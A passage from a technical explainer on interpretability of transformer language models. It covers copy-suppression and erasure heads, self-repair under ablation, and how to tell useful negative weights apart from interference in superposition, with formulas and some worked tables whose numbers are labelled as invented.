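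In a stricter version, the researchers recalculated the attention using only the predicted tokens' unembedding directions. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. The explanation of what the head writes is therefore stronger than the explanation of why it attends where it does.

The head also lowers the logits of words related to the source token. In 42% of the cases of strong attention, the source token was among the ten most lowered tokens but was not the most lowered one. In 90% of those cases, the most lowered token was a variant of the source, such as " prison" when the head attended to " prisons". An attribution that lists only the exact source token's logit would understate the suppression.

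### What copy suppression would look like in two layers

The head in GPT-2 small has ten layers below it. In principle two attention layers are enough, because the suppressing head needs only an earlier prediction in its query. Suppose that a first-layer head $g$ copies " love" to the current position and a second-layer head $h$ suppresses it. The part of $h$'s attention score that matters is a Q-composition term:

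$$\sum_k A^g_{ik}\,\big(W_E^T\,(W^g_{OV})^T\,W^h_{QK}\,W_E\big)_{s_k,\,s_j}$$

Here $i$ is the current position, $g$ copies from position $k$, and $h$ might attend to position $j$. If the diagonal entries of the matrix are large and positive, $h$ attends to whichever tokens $g$ has copied. If the diagonal of $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is also negative, $h$ lowers those tokens' logits.

In a path table, the suppression then appears in the row for the path from " love" through $h$ alone. The first-layer head is absent from that row even though it caused the attention, just as the previous-token head is absent from the main row for induction.

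The published evidence is from larger models. In GPT-2 medium, the query test for L10H7 identified two of the three heads that most strongly lowered the right name in Wang and colleagues' task. *Copy Suppression* also reports weaker cases in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and were trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), so neither tied embeddings nor dropout can be necessary for suppression. With tied embeddings, the direct path tends to predict that the current token will repeat. Suppressing heads might have formed to counteract that, but the weaker cases in Pythia need another explanation.

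Another proposal is that the heads reduce overconfidence, as the researchers say L10H7 does. But they also report that removing L10H7's direct contribution changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, whereas removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. Because the two statements conflict, this result only weakly supports the proposal. Separate evidence comes from the entropy of the predictions, which L10H7 increases while most other heads decrease it.

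Copy suppression also affects the induction tests. On repeated random tokens, the right next token has appeared before, and induction heads have already raised it. Copy-suppressing heads respond to this combination. Across several models, the heads that lowered the right token in this test tended also to lower the right name in Wang and colleagues' sentences. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 ranked first on both. A head can therefore have a negative row for the right token even when the induction mechanism is working.

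### Suppression spread over many heads

In larger models, suppression can be spread across too many heads to notice by examining them one at a time. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave Qwen3-4B twelve example sentences with labels such as "foo" and "bar", then asked it to label another sentence. They scored each answer by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

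About ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call "brakes", push down the label that the model saw most recently. They chose these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Replacing all 24 outputs with their averages raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while doing the same to 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. Replacing any single brake raised it by at most 0.13 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head raised the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but the top 24 together raised it by 1.90.

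The brakes make the order of the examples matter less, although they also lower the average margin and so look harmful by that measure alone. The readers attend more to late examples than to early ones, and without the brakes the model tends to predict whichever label came last. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because recency reduces accuracy more on those prompts, but it didn't. Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats after that training and by 1.44 nats after training on prompts with few examples, so their origin is still unknown.

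### Erasure in a four-layer model

Some pairs of large opposite contributions are almost unrelated to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that, because many components share the residual stream, some might delete what earlier ones wrote to free up space. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) found a case of this in gelu-4l, a model with four layers of eight heads each, MLP layers, normalisation, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

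They measured how much of a component's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with a projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

If $a$ is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means that the output $b$ is fully present, and a ratio of 0 means that none of it remains along its own direction. If $a$ is another component's output, a negative ratio means that this other component removes some of $b$.

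Across 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head L0H2 stayed near 1 from the first attention layer through the end of layer 1 (counting layers from 0), then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads consistently wrote against L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

These six heads might write in the same fixed direction whatever L0H2 outputs, so a negative ratio alone doesn't show that they respond to it. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from their value input and left everything else in place, which cuts the V-composition between L0H2 and the six heads. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on this V-composition.

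Erasure distorts direct logit attribution because a head's output and its later erasure are counted in different rows. Janiak and colleagues took the model's top two predictions at every position of 30 texts and compared what L0H2 added to their logit difference with what the six later heads added through L0H2's output. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70 and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. This is less than the projection ratio of 90.7% partly because that ratio ignores whatever the later heads write at right angles to L0H2's output, which can still affect the logits.

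A path split puts the two halves together. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Path | " bottom" minus " top" |
|---|---|
| Through L0H2 only | 2.0 |
| Through L0H2, then the layer-2 heads | −1.8 |
| From the embeddings through the layer-2 heads only | 1.0 |

Listing contributions by head would give 2.0 for L0H2 and −0.8 for the layer-2 heads, which suggests that the layer-2 heads push down the predicted token. Grouping the paths by whether they pass through L0H2 gives 0.2 for the paths that do and 1.0 for the rest.

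To test whether L0H2's apparent contributions carried any information, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding rows lined up with the head's output and wrote prompts that those tokens would complete. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with " bottom". L0H2 seemed to favour " bottom" over " top", but its attribution hardly changed when the researchers fed it 300 unrelated texts instead of the prompt. The same replacement strongly affected the four other heads with the highest attributions. L0H2 would have seemed to support " bottom" in any text, so its attribution is not evidence that it used information from the prompt.

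The study covers one head in one model and tests only the writing and removal of L0H2's output. If the point of erasure is to free up space, some component should read that output before layer 2 removes it, and these experiments don't identify one.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components make up for part of the loss when a researcher removes a component. Wang and colleagues saw this when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects in the model.

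Copy suppression produces self-repair without any special backup mechanism. If nothing predicts " love", the suppressing head has no reason to attend to it. Suppose these are the contributions to the logit of " love" minus that of " war" in a two-layer model:

| | Intact | Copying head removed | Removed, later attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suppressing head | −2.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
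| Everything else | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −1.9 | −3.5 |

The copying head directly contributes 3.0, but removing it lowers the total by only 1.4 because the suppressing head's negative contribution shrinks by 1.6. If later attention is frozen, removing the copying head lowers the total by the full 3.0. An ordinary ablation would therefore make the copying head look about half as important as the path table does. Both numbers are correct, but the ablation includes the suppressing head's response, and the difference of 1.6 measures this repair.

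*Copy Suppression* measures how much each later head contributes to the repair in GPT-2 small. If $x_c$ is head $c$'s contribution to the logit difference before the name movers are gone and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards, the head's share is

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. Much of the rest comes from "backup" heads, which copy names rather than suppress them. The name movers' output keeps these heads from attending to the name it contains. When that output is removed, they attend to the name and raise its logit.

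| Head | When the name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup head | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

The researchers tested the suppressing heads by replacing the input they received from the name movers with the corresponding input from sentences about other people. Before the change, the heads attended more to the right name than to the repeated one. Afterwards, the gap in attention was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The part of the name movers' output along the right name's unembedding direction explained only some of this response, and even less of the backup heads' response.

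L11H10 also compensates when L10H7 is removed. L10H7 normally suppresses a token before L11H10 runs, so removing it leaves L11H10 with a stronger prediction to suppress. Removing L10H7 alone therefore underestimates the model's total suppression, and measuring the total requires removing both heads.

### Observations that tell the accounts apart

Erasure also produces relaxation, so relaxation is not a reliable sign of copy suppression. If L0H2 writes nothing, the layer-2 heads have nothing to remove, and their negative contribution disappears. In copy suppression, the earlier head affects the later head through its query, which determines where it attends, whereas in erasure it does so through the value, which determines what the later head copies.

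Suppose an earlier head raises a token's logit and a later head lowers it. If normalisation scales stay fixed, the accounts predict the following for the later head's negative contribution.

| Test | Rule about the input | Copy suppression | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the earlier head's output everywhere | Stays | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Remove it, with later attention frozen | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |
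| Remove it only from the later head's query | Stays | Shrinks | Stays |
| Remove it only from the later head's value | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |
| Find the negative row in the path table | Through the later head alone | Through the later head alone | Through both heads |

The second and fifth tests take the least work, since the path table already contains the answer. Removing the later head is much less informative, because the token's logit rises under all three accounts. The correlation that Janiak and colleagues found would not distinguish the accounts either, because a head that suppresses strong predictions more than weak ones would also produce large negative contributions wherever the earlier head's contributions are large and positive.

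Changing the text can sometimes help distinguish copy suppression from erasure. Copy suppression needs an earlier copy of the predicted token and should vanish without one, but L0H2's contribution to " bottom" was the same in unrelated texts. Erasure could also affect a head whose output varies from text to text, so such variation doesn't rule it out.

A real head can also fit two columns. L10H7 responds to predictions through its query, but the stricter tests left much of its attention unexplained. For the brakes in Qwen3-4B, the effect of example order fits both a rule against the most recent label and copy suppression, because the readers favour the most recent label. Removing the readers' output from the brakes' queries and checking whether the brakes still write against that label would distinguish the two explanations.

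## How can useful suppression be told apart from noise in the weights?

A negative term in a path table may have no use. A small model has to fit many connections into few dimensions, so learning one connection shifts others that the training data gave no reason to change. Some of these accidental shifts lower a logit, while others raise one, and a negative term elsewhere may only be cancelling that increase. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies this problem in a trained one-layer transformer by measuring how much a connection changes the predictions and whether it improves them.

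### More connections than dimensions

The direct path contributes to each candidate token's logit the dot product of the current token's embedding and the candidate's row of $W_U$. If all the rows were at right angles to each other, an embedding could raise one logit without changing the others, but that would take as many dimensions as tokens. The model that Turner, Wu and Batson trained has 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream, so its rows can't all be at right angles.

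Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. If these are the rows for A, B and C, an embedding that raises B's logit by 2 also lowers the logits of A and C by 1 each. This doesn't harm the predictions, because A and C fall equally and the softmax ignores any shift that all tokens share.

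With four tokens in the plane, the side effects do matter. Let the rows for A, B, C and D point right, up, left and down. An embedding that raises B by 2 also lowers D by 2 and leaves A and C unchanged. Anyone reading the weights would find strong suppression of D, even if fitting the data only required raising B.

The survey also gives a lower bound on the overlap. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions,

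$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac{d\,(d-m)}{m}$$

With 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.06, so raising one token's logit by 4 typically shifts another's by about 0.24 up or down. One such shift hardly matters, but if the embedding of "IN" has to raise a hundred tokens' logits by 4 each, every other token receives a hundred shifts, which add up to about 2.4 if their signs are random. Trained rows differ in length and are not random, so this is only a rough estimate of the scale.

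*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the same effect between any two sets of features that communicate through a narrow layer, and calls the unwanted connections interference weights. In one of its toy models, a network had to reproduce a known table of connections between 128 features using only 16 dimensions. Intended and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off on size could separate them. But every intended connection was zero or positive, so this toy model contains no example of intended suppression.

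### A whole model as virtual weights

The language model has four attention heads and an MLP layer of 1,024 neurons. It has 2.9 million parameters, about 0.8 million of them outside the embedding and unembedding. Turner, Wu and Batson trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has no normalisation, so the direct, attention and MLP paths add up to the logits without a frozen scale. The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept its error as a separate correction to the logits.

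They then multiplied out every chain of matrices that links two units. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions, because this model adds position embeddings to the residual stream.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions, rounded) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logit | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Attended token or position to logit, through a head | 83.9 |
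| Attended token or position to feature, through a head | 83.9 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Query token or position to key token or position | 104.9 |
| Total | 331.4 |

The result has over a hundred times as many numbers as the original model, because every pair of units gets its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream. The weights are the same for every text, and together with the correction they reproduce the original model's output exactly.

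Invented numbers show how "E" can win after "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", although each path ranks a different wrong token first:

| Path | " Mrs" | "ely" | "ATION" | "E" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Attention | −1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| MLP | 0 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The real direct path is the sum of two terms, one from the token and one from its position. For the token "IN", the token term most increases the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in training, and other paths offset that increase.

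In a path table, those negative contributions look like suppression of a plausible rival. They improve the prediction by offsetting that large positive weight. But the error they correct comes from the model's own direct path, and nothing in the text made "utions" plausible.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the output distribution would move if the weight were zero. For a weight $w$ on the logit of token $t$, it is

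$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[a^2\,p_t(1-p_t)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the activity of the weight's source. For a direct-path weight, $a$ is 1 where the source token is the current token and 0 elsewhere. For a path through a head, $a$ is the head's total attention to the source token. The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ is close to zero when the model gives $t$ almost no probability, so a large weight such as the one from "IN" to "utions" can still have very low effectiveness.

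Helpfulness is the average rise in loss after removing the weight. Removal lowers the logit of $t$ by $aw$, which multiplies the softmax's denominator by $1-p_t(1-e^{-aw})$. If $t$ is also the next token $y$, the loss rises by a further $aw$:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\!\big(1-p_t(1-e^{-aw})\big)+a\,w\,\mathbf{1}[y=t]\Big]$$

A positive value means that the weight lowers the loss, and a negative value means that it is harmful.

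In the one-layer A B A example, the direct path's −2 leaves A with a probability of 0.107. Removing the −2 raises the loss by 0.519 nats if B or C comes next and lowers it by 1.481 nats if A does. If A follows in a fraction $f$ of cases, the helpfulness is $0.519-2f$, so the −2 helps on average when A follows less than 26% of the time.

The formula can be rearranged to show when a weight does harm. Let $p'$ be the output distribution without the weight, and let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(p/p')$ under $p$. Then

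$$\text{helpfulness}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,p')\big]+w\,\mathbb{E}\big[a\,(\mathbf{1}[y=t]-p_t)\big]$$

The first term is exactly what effectiveness estimates, and it can't be negative. The second is the weight times the gap between how often $t$ occurs and the probability the model gives it. In the A B A case, the two terms sum to $0.306-2(f-0.107)$. A negative weight therefore does harm only where the model under-predicts $t$ by enough that the second term outweighs the first.

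For the direct path, training would bring that gap to zero if it could set each entry freely. Every entry would then be helpful or have no effect. A harmful entry, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", shows that training did not reach that point. Compression is the obvious possible cause, but the model's loss was still falling when training ended, so more training might have removed some of the harm.

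### What helpfulness compares

Removing a weight compares it with zero, which is not always the relevant alternative. If A follows 20% of the time, removing the −2 raises the average loss by 0.119 nats, so the entry counts as helpful. But the best entry would be −1.26, which would lower the loss by another 0.038 nats. Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference that differ on such a case. Under the first, a weight is real if removing all of it would raise the loss, so the −2 is real. The second compares the learned weight with an ideal one, so the excess of −0.74 would be interference.

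The zero point of a single logit is also arbitrary. After centring, the direct path's entry for A is −1.33 instead of −2, and it would count as helpful only if A followed less than 19.5% of the time. Centring can therefore switch a weight near the boundary from helpful to harmful without changing the model, so anyone scoring individual entries should state whether the column was centred.

Effectiveness has a different weakness, which matters especially for suppression. It uses the token's probability with the weight in place, which successful suppression makes small. For the −2 entry, the estimate is 0.19 nats and the exact divergence is 0.31. If the entry were −6, the estimate would fall to 0.04 although the exact value would rise to 0.62. For a positive weight on an unlikely token, the estimate is too high instead. The exact formula for helpfulness also takes little compute for weights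 that act directly on a logit, so it is the safer measure for strongly negative ones.

### Whether the suppressed term is itself useful

A correction can have a positive helpfulness score whether the data require it or it cancels noise. Telling these cases apart also requires scoring the positive term.

In the A B A model, the head raises A's logit by 2. By the same formula, this helps if A follows more than 4.8% of the time. If A follows between 4.8% and 26% of the time, the head's +2 and the direct path's −2 both help. For comparison, suppose the direct path adds 4 to the logit of "utions", a token that never comes next, and another path subtracts 4, leaving its odds at one in a thousand.

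| Removed | A B A, with A following 10.7% of the time | "utions" after "IN" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive term | Loss rises by 0.116 | Loss falls by 0.001 |
| Negative term | Loss rises by 0.306 | Loss rises by 0.052 |
| Both | No change | No change |

The negative term helps in both columns, but in the second it helps only because it cancels a harmful term. Its score there is also much larger than that term's harm, because the cancellation has already removed most of the harm.

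Removing both terms changes nothing in either column, so removing them on a single text can't distinguish the two cases. Removing them across many texts can, because the head's contribution to A varies while the direct path's −2 stays fixed. In texts where the head adds nothing to A, removing both terms raises A's logit by 2, and where the head adds more than 2, removing both lowers it. If the head adds more to A in texts where A is more likely to follow, removing the pair raises the loss. Removing a pair of weights whose contributions always cancel would leave the loss unchanged.

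Another check is to train the model again from a different random seed. When Olah and colleagues did this with a toy model, the intended weights were positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. This comparison is easy for direct-path entries because models with the same tokeniser have the same tokens and logits, so there are no learned features to match first. In toy models trained for longer, the interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree as the intended weights did. The researchers describe their results as preliminary. The intended weights were also never negative, so whether agreement between seeds can identify useful suppression remains untested.

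### What the trained model's weights look like

In the trained model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

A weight's size alone was sometimes a good guide to whether it was useful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the first bytes of Chinese characters. Its most negative weights lower tokens such as " European" and " fran". This suppression makes sense because those tokens seldom belong in Chinese text. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, particularly French, but its largest weights raise Arabic-script tokens. Those weights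 were ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved them down the ranking, but other harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

To look beyond individual features, the researchers sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness and measured how helpful each one was over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

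We would expect training to produce this pattern, because a harmful weight produces a strong corrective gradient only if it affects the output. Effectiveness can therefore identify useful suppression only when it is extremely high, since a negative weight of middling effectiveness could just as well be harmful.

In a second sample of 7,765 weights, drawn at random, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and about 13% had no effect. The remaining 40% or so raised the loss on average, although many of the means were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The effects of the helpful weights summed to $1.44\times10^{-4}$ nats, about thirteen times the total of $1.12\times10^{-5}$ nats for the harmful ones.

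### How many weights can go

If interference weights are mostly ineffective, removing the least effective weights should increase the loss only slightly. Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The full model's loss on this text was 3.38 nats. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance got much worse.

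Removing weights by effectiveness did far better than removing them by size, both overall and within every family except negative feature-to-logit weights, through which MLP features directly suppress tokens. The underestimate described above may partly explain this exception. A feature that has pushed a token's probability close to zero gets a low effectiveness score, even if the token would become likely again without it. Anyone using effectiveness to clear noise from a path table should therefore check the negative rows from features separately.

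Many of the 85% of weights that were pruned were probably slightly helpful, and the losses from removing them add up to the 0.07 nats, so the pruning curve doesn't show that the pruned weights are all noise. The small increase in loss also doesn't show that the harmful weights have gone, because the remaining middle range contains both helpful and harmful weights.

### Suppression that holds back a feature

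Negative weights can also act on a feature before it affects the logits, as they do for the transcoder feature that responds to newlines in blocks of declarations. This feature is weakly active at some other whitespace tokens, and it raises the logits of newlines and other whitespace.

Across 271 texts, position alone never supplied enough input to activate the feature, although the feature's largest positive direct weights come from positions. Attention also carries position information to it, but with the opposite sign. The two inputs nearly cancelled, and the remainder reached at most about 30% of the input needed for activation. The newline token's own direct weight is small and positive, while those of other whitespace tokens are strongly negative.

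Attention supplies the rest, because at newlines and other whitespace alike the heads attend to signs of program code such as "public" and ");". Suppose the feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 5, and the attention supplies 6:

| Current token | Direct weight | Attention needed | Total input | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Active |
| Other whitespace | −4.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | Inactive |

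The numbers are invented, but Turner, Wu and Batson found the same arrangement in the model, where the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight were among the most effective and helpful inputs to the feature. Unlike the negative terms that cancel "utions", these weights offset an input that is useful elsewhere, since the attention input that has to be suppressed at a space is needed at a newline.

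A path split with frozen activations would miss this suppression when it works. At the whitespace token the feature is inactive, so every path through it contributes zero, including the path that kept it inactive. The researchers therefore recomputed the feature without the weight. In the example, removing the −4 raises the input from 2 to 6 and activates the feature, so this method attributes the difference to the weight.

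### The cost of scoring a single weight

Helpfulness measures a weight's value almost directly, but estimating it takes a lot of data because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the average is small and its sign uncertain. For weights on logits, one can compute the average from an ordinary run. For weights on features or attention scores, it takes so much computation that the researchers relied on samples, even in a model of 2.9 million parameters. Olah and colleagues expect that running the exact tests on all the weights of a large model would be impractical, because every pair of features would need its own test.

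With a billion tokens, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. The full set of virtual weights lowers the loss by 4.94 nats compared with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. An equal split among 331 million weights gives $1.5\times10^{-8}$ nats each, which is a rough standard for calling a suppressing weight important.

Removing weights one at a time also misses their joint effects, as the cancelling pairs showed. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rank weights jointly. Their method scores each weight and keeps only the top-ranked ones, varying the number kept from step to step, while gradient descent adjusts the scores to lower the pruned model's loss. When they used this ranking to prune a replica of the 128-feature toy model, the loss fell below that of the full model, so some of the discarded weights were harmful as a group. The replica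 has only 16,384 virtual weights and, unlike the original, keeps its first matrix fixed, so it is unclear how well the ranking would work on the 331 million weights of even a tiny language model.

This kind of pruning does not produce a smaller version of the original network. Each virtual weight is a product of matrices that thousands of other virtual weights share, so no edit to the model's own parameters would delete the virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" and leave everything else unchanged. The measures describe the expanded model, in which every weight is separate.

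### Different units, different noise

Whether a weight counts as useful suppression or noise also depends on the units it connects. The vocabulary defines the tokens and logits, so the "utions" example doesn't depend on learned features. Weights to and from the transcoder's features are harder to judge, because some of those features respond to several unrelated things, and a weight that looks harmful for one meaning may be useful for another.

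Even after a generous filter, this set of units leaves too many weights to read. In the random sample, 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, but reaching 99% took 13.6% of the weights, which would be about 45 million in the whole model. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the problem is the units and that a better scoring method wouldn't help much. For example, a single weight from word endings to word beginnings might replace thousands of weights between individual tokens.

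Parameter decomposition instead splits the trained matrices into components that sum to the original. Shi and colleagues applied a version to a four-layer language model of about 67 million parameters. Their decomposition had 38,912 simple components, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied how many were available. The method requires that the components it marks as unimportant can be removed in any combination, a kind of joint test that single-weight scores lack. The trained decomposition doesn't fully meet this requirement, since a targeted search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. Nobody has yet tested whether these methods separate intended connections from interference where the interference is known in advance.
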